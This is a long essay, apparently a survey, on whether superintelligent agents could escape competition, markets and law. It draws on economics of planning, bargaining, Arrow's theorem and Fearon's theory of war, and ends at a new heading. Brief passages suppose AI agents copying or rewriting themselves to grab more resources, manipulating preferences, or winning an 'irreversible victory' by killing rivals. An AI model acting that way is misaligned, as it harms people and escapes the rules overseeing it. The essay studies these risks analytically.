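Christiano made a similar calculation in his exchange with Critch. Suppose most agents save 99 percent of their income and one saves only 95 percent. He estimated that the lower saver's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is smaller, a little under a third. He concluded that keeping people safe and comfortable would cost a rich economy so little that competition would not have time to eliminate those who paid for it. Critch agreed that the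 long-run cost is small but expected the damage to come earlier, while several powers are racing to develop AI and a slight advantage in speed might let one of them threaten the rest.

### Compete now, spend later

Intelligence threatens the third assumption most. *Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013) argues that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness as such. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather and defend resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. If both plan far enough ahead, they will behave alike until they use what they have gathered. On this account, the people with the most influence in a thousand years will be descended, in one way or another, from those who care now about what happens then.

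Christiano gives two reasons why history looks so different. Animals, including people, rarely work backwards from a distant goal, so they have evolved drives that lead them to multiply without such planning. They also can't pass on their values reliably. Children grow up to disagree with their parents, and a foundation gradually takes on the values of the staff it hires. These are limits of human minds and human reproduction, and a superintelligence wouldn't have them if it could plan over centuries and copy itself exactly.

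*Shouldn't we expect that ultimately the only thing selected for is mostly caring about long run power?* treats values and planning as substitutes. An agent can stay competitive because it wants the things that competition rewards, or because it plans well enough to pursue them as a means to something else. Competition would then select more for values among early AI systems, which may be as short-sighted as people, and more for planning ability among later, more strategic systems.

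Shulman considers an extreme case, a race to settle other galaxies between a civilisation that wants to create happy lives and one, which he calls the Locusts, that wants only to expand. Both send out probes that build more probes. The first civilisation's probes also need instructions to create happy lives once the expansion is over, but these instructions take up so little room that Shulman thinks they might slow the probes by only a trillionth. After ten billion light years, the probes would be a hundredth of a light year behind. In an infinite universe, even this handicap would eventually be fatal, but in ours the expansion of space puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, so the race ends before the handicap matters. Error-correcting codes could keep the instructions intact from one generation of probes to the next.

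Commenting on Shulman's argument, Hanson agreed that patient colonists could keep a large share this way, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. This reply to the argument from competition does depend on intelligence, and it is strong because it shows that competition need not destroy the competitors' values.

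A patient civilisation can hardly escape competition while the race lasts, because it has to do almost everything the Locusts do. In the growth example, the slower group could keep half of everything by giving up its pleasures for 1,000 periods, but competition would decide how it lived throughout that time. Its members would keep their values without being free to act on them. They would also need strong defences or an agreement to assure them that their rivals wouldn't attack when they stopped to enjoy what they had.

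A commenter on Christiano's essay raised a different doubt. A mind that reliably keeps the same values and plans over very long periods may be slower or need more resources than one that doesn't, and may lose before it benefits from its patience. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future is weak in the long run, unless it first wins some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. That exception is large, because patience only helps those who survive the early part of the competition, when a reckless competitor might do the most damage.

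### When there is nothing to agree on

Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) argues that Alexander's essay doesn't clearly separate two problems. In the first, competition leaves all the participants worse off than they could be, as in an arms race or on the polluted lake. They all have a reason to seek an agreement, and better technology may make agreements easier to enforce. In the second, agents with good values lose because they can't or won't copy the winning strategy, and the winners are satisfied with the result.

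Carlsmith uses locusts too, but gives them a greater advantage than Shulman does. Suppose burning a whole galaxy lets a civilisation reach the next one 1 percent faster. A civilisation that wanted to fill galaxies with happy people could gain this speed only by destroying galaxies it wanted to fill. If its rival wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips, the two could agree to slow down, since both would otherwise lose galaxies they wanted to use. Locusts would refuse, because they like burning galaxies.

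Less exotic agents could have the same advantage. One competitor may be willing to lie when another isn't. One may have fragile human beings to protect, while its rival has only machines. An agent that doesn't care what its successors value can save the effort of making sure they have the right values. In each case, the more scrupulous agent may understand its rival's strategy perfectly and still refuse to use it. Greater intelligence would then help only if it let the agent find another strategy that worked as well, which it sometimes might. If it didn't, and the rival had nothing to gain from a deal, the scrupulous agent would have to prevent such rivals from arising or overpower them. This is why Alexander ends up hoping for a single ruler strong enough to suppress all competition.

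## Could a sufficiently intelligent planner replace markets?

A ruler who suppressed all competition would have to take over its role in allocating resources, deciding, for example, how much steel goes into bridges and how much into surgical instruments. Markets now settle such questions through prices, and economists have argued since 1920 about whether a central planner could settle them instead. A successful planner would let people escape markets, but they would still live under the plan's rules.

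### The socialist calculation debate

The debate began in Vienna, where the economist Otto Neurath thought the First World War had shown that a government could direct a whole economy, perhaps without money. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 with an argument that *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) sets out in three steps. If the state owns all the land, factories and machines, there is no market for them. Without a market, they have no prices that reflect how scarce they are. Without such prices, a planner can't tell which of the many technically possible projects are worth their cost. Engineers may know how to build a railway through a mountain or around it, but not which route uses up less of what people want for other purposes.

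Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, argued in 1936 that a planning board could set prices itself and correct them by trial and error. The board would lower the price of copper if it piled up in warehouses and raise it if stocks ran down. Later in life, Lange thought a computer could solve the equations for prices in under a second. In 1962, the Soviet computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for planning, but according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* (2026), the authorities balked at the cost, and his plan was never tested.

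Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that planning would be a matter of pure logic for someone who had all the facts, but objected that nobody has them all. Much of the knowledge that matters in an economy is about particular times and places, such as that a certain machine is standing idle or that a ship is about to leave half empty. Official statistics can't capture this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details.

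Prices let people act on such knowledge without collecting it. Suppose tin becomes scarcer because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, and a canning firm on the other side of the world uses less tin. Some firms switch to other metals, whose prices rise in turn. Thousands of people end up saving tin wherever they can do so most cheaply, though few of them know why it became scarce.

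Hayek also thought that even a single mind with all the data would need numbers much like prices. Suppose a planner has 100 tonnes of tin. Each of the first 60 tonnes used for solder brings 9 units of benefit, and each tonne used for cans brings 5. The best plan is 60 tonnes for solder and 40 for cans, so one tonne more or less changes the total benefit by 5. If an engineer proposes a new use worth 7 units a tonne, the planner can compare 7 with 5 and take the tin from the cans, without reworking the whole plan. A planner could therefore abolish buying and selling and still keep something like a price for tin. But this price would be a step in one mind's reasoning rather than the result of trade between owners, so it would not be an institution.

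### Is the calculation too large?

People who cite Hayek against planning may mean that there is too much to compute, that people can't pass on much of what they know, that some knowledge arises only through competition, or that people would change their behaviour in response to the plan. Greater intelligence would help much more with some of these problems than with others.

Greater intelligence would help a planner most with computation. As Martinelli points out in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Hayek himself conceded that calculating prices centrally was not logically contradictory. A planner also only has to do better than the market, which is far from perfect, and it can start with an approximate plan and keep correcting it.

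*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner estimated demand, with some error, and calculated how much each sector had to produce, including the goods other sectors would use up. Each system's score combined eleven kinds of loss, such as unmet needs, inequality and pollution. Over ten simulated economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for a market with extra trading to even out prices and risks.

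Fernández Salguero warns against taking this as evidence for planning. The planner used information about which goods go into making others, but the firms did not. The simulation also assumed that the planner violated no rights. In one typical economy, about 41 percent of sectors had no firm at all, so the market could hardly have met demand. The exercise does show that the arithmetic is easy at this scale, which would not have surprised Mises or Hayek.

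### When local knowledge can travel

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't fully put into words. Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is reacting to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings, but she couldn't list these cues. Polanyi thought driving also depended on tacit knowledge, but machines have now learned to drive from examples, without anyone putting the skill into words.

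In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask who should own a business if AI makes tacit knowledge transferable. Suppose two managers each run a café and can work together only if a headquarters coordinates them. All three put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and then divide the earnings according to what each contributes.

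We can measure these contributions by supposing that the three arrive one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and that each receives whatever their arrival adds. In half of the orders, a manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what they can earn alone. In a sixth, the manager arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, the manager arrives last. The manager's reward for effort is the average over all six orders, and ownership of the cafés affects the first two cases.

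Let *v* be what an extra hour of a manager's effort adds when that manager works with headquarters and only their own café. The result depends on two other quantities:

- λ (lambda), the coordination multiplier, is how many times larger this gain becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. It is at least 1.
- α (alpha), local autonomy, is the fraction of *v* that the extra hour would add if the manager worked alone in a café they owned. It lies between 0 and 1.

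If headquarters owns both cafés, a manager alone has nothing to work with, so the first two cases together bring λ*v*/6. If the managers own the cafés, these cases bring *v*/6 + α*v*/2. Managers therefore have more reason to make an effort under central ownership if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which is the same as

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better whenever this condition holds. It may be better even when the condition fails, if what headquarters does matters much more than what the managers do.

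Suppose *v* is $12, λ is 2 and α is 0.2. An extra hour then brings the manager $4 under central ownership (2 × 12/6) and $3.20 under local ownership (12/6 + 0.2 × 12/2). Both figures leave out the part that is the same in the two cases. The condition holds because λ is greater than 1.6. If α were 0.5, the extra hour would bring $5 under local ownership, and λ would have to exceed 2.5 for the condition to hold.

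All this assumes that headquarters can hold the managers' local knowledge. If only the managers can hold it, headquarters can own both cafés but can't use the second one without its manager. Headquarters therefore gains nothing from coordination when it works with only one manager, and the manager's reward under central ownership falls to 12/6, or $2.

| Manager's reward for an extra hour | Headquarters owns the cafés | Managers own the cafés |
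|---|---|---|
| **Only the manager can hold the knowledge** | $2.00 | $3.20 |
| **The knowledge can move to headquarters** | $4.00 | $3.20 |

The top row summarizes Hayek's argument. In the bottom row, AI has made the knowledge transferable, and the advantage has shifted to headquarters.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider a headquarters that can't keep track of everything. If there are *N* similar cafés and it can process information about only *K* of them, central ownership is better when

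λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 of them, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. AI makes centralisation easier here too, by raising *K*.

The model is a good answer to the claim that knowledge must always stay with the person on the spot, but it still includes property and bargaining. It compares two ways of assigning ownership, and even the more centralised one is a firm whose managers bargain over their share.

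### Would one firm take over?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They point to Mrs. Fields Cookies, which by the late 1980s used software to schedule when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of the sector's sales has risen from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. These trends fit the prediction, but they began long before AI could capture much tacit knowledge, and changes in finance and competition policy may explain part of them.

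In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb replies that knowledge could just as well move the other way, from the centre outwards. Managers at a café chain's headquarters know a great deal about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions already follow a manual. With AI to forecast demand and manage stock, a café owner might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also expects the technology to spread quickly, and doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could also carry headquarters' knowledge outwards, but they expect centralisation to prevail where local decisions depend heavily on one another. The two sides disagree mainly about how large λ is compared with α, which nobody has measured for an economy run by AI.

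Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, uses a different argument to reach a stronger conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Large firms can spread their fixed costs over more sales, but they also employ more people who hide bad news, compete for promotion and need watching. Dai argues that the resulting costs grow faster than the number of employees and eventually stop a firm from growing. If all the workers were copies of one AI loyal to the chief executive, nearly all these costs would disappear. Dai sees no efficiency reason why one AI shouldn't then run everything, and thinks some countries might put their whole economy under one AI to outcompete the rest.

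Shared aims would do more than intelligence to make copies of an AI easier to coordinate. Brilliant employees with separate ambitions would still need watching, while mediocre copies with the same aim would make mistakes but have no reason to hide them. Copies would also weaken Hayek's argument about local knowledge, because a planner could station one in every café and whoever had the local knowledge would then be part of the planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that signal delays would leave some decisions to local machines even in an economy run entirely by AI. If those machines shared one aim, however, they would have no need to trade with one another. Dai's conclusion depends on the copies staying loyal as they learn different things in different places.

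### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Cosmos Institute stresses that competition creates knowledge as well as spreading it, so even a planner that knew everything its citizens knew might lack knowledge that a market would have produced. When Akio Morita of Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, the company's research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so no survey could have revealed the demand beforehand.

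In another of Cosmos Institute's examples, from the economist Israel Kirzner, a mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her crying child. She then sees that it is just marbles in a plastic container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but didn't think to use them. A superintelligence would presumably make this sort of mistake much less often.

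The Walkman is a harder case, because somebody had to make it and see how people used it. A superintelligence might predict their reactions well enough to skip many such trials, but probably not all of them. But the example doesn't show that trials require a market. Morita overruled his own colleagues, much as a planner might, and a planner could also pay for experiments that it expected to fail. Markets have a different advantage, which is that someone whom nearly everyone thinks is wrong can still go ahead after persuading a single investor. A planner would have to protect that kind of disagreement deliberately, or its mistakes would go unchallenged throughout the economy.

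Other critics say that AI is by its nature unsuited to planning an economy. Martinelli thinks planning is impossible in principle because it would eliminate entrepreneurs, and AI can't replace their ability to set themselves new goals. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* similarly argues that people have to tell an AI what to care about. This may accurately describe many existing systems, but a superintelligence could have aims of its own and invent new ways to pursue them. Cosmos Institute's claims that AI lacks direct contact with the world and does badly at complicated social reasoning also rest largely on present systems.

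A better argument comes from the economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, whose work Knowledge Problem draws on. They distinguish computing with data from finding out what people would give up to get one thing rather than another. Even a superintelligent planner has to learn this if it is to serve people, and what people do when they have to give something up is usually better evidence than what they say. But the planner could learn it by letting people spend a fixed income in state shops and watching what they buy, as Lange's board would have done. This would abolish the market for capital goods such as bakeries but keep money and a market for consumer goods such as bread.

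### Planning for equals

People also respond to plans. If a planner gives larger flats to families who need a quiet room for work, more families will report that they need one. Cosmos Institute concludes that there is no fixed economy for a planner to model. A superintelligence could probably foresee most of what humans would do, including their attempts to mislead it, and plan for it. Predicting and planning for other superintelligences would be much harder.

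An argument Hayek developed for another purpose suggests that even a superintelligent planner might be unable to replace markets. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), he argued that people will never be able to explain their own minds completely in physical terms. *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought* (Lewis 2017) sets out his reasoning. To explain something, a mind has to classify it, and anything that classifies must be more complex than each of the things it classifies. A mind can therefore fully explain only things less complex than itself, which excludes itself and its equals. On this view, a superintelligence might plan for humans but not for other superintelligences. It also couldn't fully model an economy it belonged to, because the economy would be more complex than any of its members.

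This argument is partly right. A mind with *n* bits of memory would generally need all of them to record the exact state of another mind of the same size, leaving none for working out a plan. But a planner rarely needs such a complete record. A baker can predict how much bread the people on a street will buy without understanding a single customer's brain, and Hayek used the example of tin mainly to show how little each person needs to know.

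In *Hayek and the Machines*, Caton (2025) connects Hayek's limit with Alan Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. In some cases there is no general shortcut to running the program and waiting. But this doesn't distinguish a planner's equals from simpler minds, because even some very short programs are extremely hard to predict. The theorem also concerns every possible program, while a planner only has to deal with the agents that exist. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) derives results about economic calculation from explicit axioms, but it excludes any planner, such as a deity, that lacks the limits Mises and Hayek had in mind.

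Conflict creates a firmer limit. Suppose a planner sends inspectors to whichever of two harbours it expects a smuggler to use. If the smuggler can work out the planner's choice, she goes to the other harbour, and the prediction fails however intelligent the planner is. A human smuggler could seldom work out what a superintelligence would do, but one as intelligent as the planner often might. The planner then does best by choosing at random, and if the two harbours are equally useful to the smuggler, it catches her half the time.

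An honest captain who only wants her cargo unloaded will tell the planner where she is going, so it doesn't need to model her mind. Most cases lie between these two. Suppose two agents want the same tonne of tin, which is worth 7 to one and 5 to the other. If the planner asks how much they need it, both will exaggerate. It could instead give the tin to the higher bidder and charge the lower bid. If both bid their true values, the first agent gets the tin for 5, and neither could gain by bidding differently unless they collude. The planner gets honest answers without reading the agents' minds, but it has to give them budgets and hold an auction.

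Hayek's argument from complexity therefore leaves open whether superintelligences could plan for one another. But it makes it plausible that a planner no more intelligent than the others would have to rely on what they told it, and would need rules that made honesty worthwhile. The same could be true in an economy of humans if Goldfarb is right about how fast AI will spread, because someone with an AI adviser as capable as the planner would be no easier to predict than another superintelligence.

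### Agents that copy and rewrite themselves

Markets might not work well among superintelligences either. Economists often defend markets with two theorems about Pareto efficiency, which means nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The first theorem shows that, under certain conditions, competitive markets lead to an efficient outcome. The second shows that, under further conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade.

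Both theorems take as given who the agents are and what they want. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) argues that the first theorem still holds in an economy with autonomous AI, but only if factors like the manipulation of people's choices and the gap between what an AI agent pursues and what its owner wants have a price, fall under a rule or stay fixed. In a companion paper, Perrier lists seven conditions that the standard proof of the second theorem would need in an economy with superintelligent agents. For example, nobody may manipulate another agent's preferences between the redistribution and the trading, and a rule or price must govern self-copying and self-modification by agents unless these don't affect the outcome. Perrier doesn't rule out other proofs of the theorem.

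Suppose ten agents that can copy themselves are about to divide 100 units of energy equally, so each expects 10. Just before the division, one of them makes ten copies of itself. Each of the twenty agents now gets 5 units, so the one that copied itself and its copies get 55 in total. If the others expect this, they will start copying themselves too.

A planner would face the same problem. If it gave more to those with greater needs, an agent could rewrite itself to need more. If it tried to satisfy as many agents as possible, they could multiply. Whether these agents traded or followed a plan, they would first need a rule about what counts as a separate agent and which of its preferences count, and each would have a stake in the rule.

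## Would perfectly rational agents still need rules?

Agents with a stake in a rule could try to settle it by bargaining. Perfectly rational agents seem well placed to do this because they would never misread a contract, lose their temper or overlook a good offer. Economists and political scientists have long studied these imaginary agents because they are simpler than people. Their results help separate problems caused by human mistakes from problems that even perfectly rational agents would face.

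### When deals cost nothing

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) describes a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and destroy her crops. The first steer destroys one ton a year, the second adds two tons and the third adds three. A ton sells for $1, so the third steer costs the farmer $3 a year.

Suppose that steer would earn the rancher $2 after his other expenses. If the law makes him pay for damage, he won't keep the steer, because he would gain $2 and owe $3. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to give it up, which would leave each of them 50 cents better off. If the steer earned him $4 instead, he would keep it under either law.

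So if bargaining is free, the size of the herd doesn't depend on who starts with the right. Economists call this the Coase theorem, although, as FindLaw notes, Coase only came close to stating it. The law still affects who pays whom. It also has to assign the right to somebody, because without initial rights there can be, in Coase's words, "no market transactions to transfer and recombine them". The farmer would be foolish to pay $2.50 if the rancher's brother could bring another steer the next day. Agents who could bargain freely would therefore still need some rights to start with, though it would matter much less which ones. A state need not supply these rights, since a shared rule that whoever arrived first keeps the land would be enough.

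Coase believed that making deals is costly. When a factory's smoke affects thousands of households, the transaction costs of a deal may be higher than what clean air is worth to them. Firms exist partly because a manager's order can replace many small bargains, and governments sometimes regulate smoke for a similar reason. Very capable agents might be able to bargain at little cost. If so, they would have much less use for managers and regulators, which supports the hope that they could escape these institutions.

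### Cheaper deals and new congestion

AI may reduce these costs well before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) consider software agents that shop, negotiate and apply for jobs on someone's behalf. An agent can ask a hundred plumbers for quotes at once, compare them and then monitor the work. Because it costs little to run, it can start haggling over a holiday rental a year and a half in advance.

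Easier communication could also lead to more rules, by making elaborate ones practical. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way to match workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they got. It requires people to rank all their possible partners, and hardly anyone will rank a thousand employers. An agent that knew its owner's tastes could do it for them. Agents could also ask awkward questions. A job applicant may want to know about maternity leave but worry that asking will hurt her chances. If both sides commit their agents in advance to ask every lawful question and pass on only the relevant answers, asking about leave reveals nothing about her.

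Low costs also create problems. Suppose 1,000 people used to send five job applications each, and now send 200 each because an agent writes them for almost nothing. Employers receive 200,000 applications instead of 5,000 for the same number of jobs. Each applicant has good reason to send more, but together they make it harder for employers to find the right person. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by reintroducing costs, for instance by charging for each post. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets websites charge agents that collect their content. Platforms may also need to verify identities, since one person can run many agents that pass for different people. Sellers may respond by making their prices harder to compare.

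Most of this is forecast, and the chapter sets superintelligence aside. A superintelligent employer could easily read 200,000 applications, so the difficulty of reading them all comes from limited intelligence. But when anybody can send a perfect letter without effort, no reader, however clever, can tell from the letter alone how much its sender wants the job.

### A buyer and a seller with secrets

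Coase noticed that the rancher might keep more cattle than he wanted in order to get a larger payment from the farmer. He thought such manoeuvres would not affect the final agreement, but they can if the farmer doesn't know what the cattle are worth to the rancher, even when talking and drafting contracts are free.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved how general this problem is. A seller owns one object that a buyer may want, and they bargain under these assumptions:

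- Each knows what the object is worth to them but knows only the odds for the other's value, and the two values are independent.
- Each value could lie anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both care only about their average gain in money, so neither minds risk.
- Either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose by it.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. An argument called the revelation principle makes it possible to prove this for every procedure at once, including haggling and sealed bids. For any procedure, one can imagine a mediator who asks both parties for their true values and then carries out the procedure for them, using the strategy each would have chosen. Neither has a reason to lie, because the mediator already does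 any bluffing that would help them. The proof therefore only has to rule out procedures in which both parties do best by telling the truth.

In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer's value is higher half the time. If the two traded in all those cases, the gain would average 1/6, counting the cases with no sale as zero.

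If the buyer pays the seller's stated value and the seller receives the buyer's stated value, neither can get a better price by lying. For an object worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.7. Someone else has to supply the missing 0.3, which equals the gain from the sale. This subsidy averages 1/6, the same as the average gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no scheme can secure every worthwhile sale with a smaller average subsidy.

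Without a subsidy, the best possible rule produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this. Both parties name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. If *s* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although a price of 0.5 would have suited both. Neither has made a mistake, because a more generous bid would win a few more deals but worsen the price in the others.

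Kang and Vondrák's *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (2019) compares this rule with a fixed price of 1/2, which each party can only accept or refuse.

| Rule | Share of worthwhile sales made | Average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All worthwhile sales (needs a subsidy) | 100% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best rule without a subsidy | 56% | 9/64 | 84% |
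| Fixed price of 1/2 | 50% | 1/8 | 75% |

The best rule misses nearly half of the worthwhile sales, but the sales it misses are those with the least to gain. The losses also vanish as the number of buyers and sellers grows. The theorem therefore matters most when a few very powerful agents each own something that nobody else can supply.

This result doesn't always hold. Suppose the seller values the item at either 1 or 4, and the buyer values it at either 0 or 3. The only worthwhile sale is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and they will always trade at a fixed price of 2. An earlier scheme by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet also achieves every worthwhile sale without a subsidy, but some people who already know their own values may expect to lose by joining. An institution would have to make them take part, or hold them to an agreement they signed before learning their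 values.

Very capable agents might instead be able to learn each other's values. A buyer might prove what the object is worth to it, perhaps by letting the seller inspect its source code. Buyers with high values would rather hide them, but if all those with low values revealed theirs, the seller could infer that any buyer who refused had a high value. Intelligence alone might not be enough to uncover values, since an agent that is very good at reading others may meet one that is equally good at hiding. Even if both values were known, the two would still have to agree on how to divide the gain.

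### Three voters going round in circles

Some choices affect a whole group, and its members can't each choose separately. For example, three agents who share a power station might have to choose between uses A, B and C. The rankings below follow an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | A | B | C |
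| **Agent 2** | B | C | A |
| **Agent 3** | C | A | B |

Two of the three agents prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each agent's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the agents vote on A and B first and then put the winner against C, C wins. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result.

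The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that replacing majority voting with some better procedure can't solve the problem completely. If there are at least three options and at least two voters, no procedure meets all of these conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking for the group, possibly with ties but never with a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
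- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

Majority voting fails the second condition. Suppose the agents instead give two points to their first choice and one to their second. In the example above, all three options get 3 points. Now suppose agent 2 moves A above C, ranking the options B, A, C. A now has 4 points and B still has 3, so the group prefers A to B, although nobody has changed their mind about those two. This method never produces a circular ranking, but it fails the fourth condition.

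Arrow's theorem rules out any single method that meets all five conditions for every combination of rankings. It doesn't show that groups can't make decisions, or that every vote produces a circular ranking. The theorem applies equally to more intelligent voters, because the proof doesn't depend on how voters arrived at their rankings.

Agents with sufficiently similar preferences can avoid the problem. Suppose they are choosing how many hours a day to run the power station, and each has a favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If the favourites are 6, 10 and 20 hours, then 10 beats every other number in a majority vote. The agents want different things, but they place the options along the same line. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no such line fits the three rankings in the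 table.

Conflicts over who gets what are harder. If the three agents split 90 units of energy equally, agents 1 and 2 can outvote agent 3 and take 45 each. Agent 3 can then offer agent 2 60 units and keep 30, which both of them prefer. Agent 1 can respond by offering agent 3 half of everything. This can go on forever, because two agents can always gain by taking from the third. Superintelligences would foresee every step but would still need some rule about when to stop.

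Perfectly rational agents might be able to drop the assumption that a group knows only how its members rank the options. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. A mind that could measure how strongly others wanted things might disagree, and the group could then choose the option with the greatest total satisfaction. But its members would first have to agree on a common scale, and each would benefit from a scale that gave its own wishes more weight. The commentary *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* mentions another possibility, which is to let people bid money to show how much they care. This favours whoever starts with the most money, so the agents would again need an initial assignment of rights.

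### Why fight when a deal is better?

If bargaining and voting fail, agents may use force. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states would ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides could have kept.

Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth $30 to each on average ($50 minus $20), so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if the first state would win with probability *p*, and war costs the first state a fraction *a* of the prize and the second a fraction *b*, both prefer any deal that gives the first state a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This holds even if the states are completely selfish, as long as they don't enjoy gambling and can divide the prize as they like.

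Fearon gives three reasons why they may still fight. The first is private information. If each state is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Fully rational states with the same information would agree about the odds, so at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know, but each gains by seeming stronger than it is, so neither can simply believe the other.

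Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the chances were even. The Japanese had better information about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. Mobilising troops is more convincing than talk, partly because it makes war more likely, so the most convincing signals can also be the most dangerous.

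Greater intelligence could still prevent many wars. Fearon distinguishes private information from misjudgement of a complicated situation, and very capable agents should misjudge less. He knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis became less confident of winning because their opponent stood firm, although rational leaders often would. This suggests that poor reasoning matters a great deal in real wars. Very capable agents might also reveal their private information by letting others inspect their forces and plans, but this is risky if their strength depends partly on surprise.

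The second reason is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. The same can happen to the two states if striking first is a big enough advantage. Suppose the attacker wins 75 percent of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either state ($75 minus $20), and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. At 60 percent, an attack is worth only $40, so neither state gains by attacking if each gets at least $40. Such a split is possible as long as the attacker's chance of winning is no higher than 70 percent.

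A shift in power can cause a war even if neither side gains by surprise. Suppose two states divide $100 this year and another $100 next year, and a war this year settles both. The declining state would win 80 percent of the time now but only 20 percent next year. Fighting now is worth $140 to it (80 percent of $200, minus the $20 cost of fighting). If it waits, it can get at most $100 this year. Next year a war would be worth nothing to it (20 percent of $100, minus $20), so its rival could demand everything. It therefore attacks, although both would do better if it got $100 this year and $50 next year. Its rival would promise this now but would have no reason to pay once it was stronger.

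In this example, both states know everything and reason perfectly, so more intelligence would not help them. More intelligence could even make things worse if one mind were improving itself quickly and its rivals could foresee the result. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states competing to develop AI, and considers the inability to commit an especially important source of risk.

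The assumption that agents can't bind their future selves might not hold for very capable agents. They might bind themselves by showing one another their source code or by merging into a single agent. Fearon mentions an older method, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so they had less reason to attack.

The third reason is that some prizes are hard to divide. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over who should be king of Spain, a position only one person could hold. Fearon finds this the least convincing of the three reasons, because one side can usually pay the other, or they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery to avoid fighting over them. Very capable agents might be better at finding ways to divide a prize or compensate whoever goes without it.

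Drawing lots also depends on commitment. If the two states draw lots for an indivisible prize worth $100, each gets $50 on average, more than the $30 it can expect from war. But once they have drawn, the loser has nothing and could still expect $30 from fighting, so the draw prevents war only if something holds the loser to the result.

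## Could superintelligent agents merge instead of living under law?

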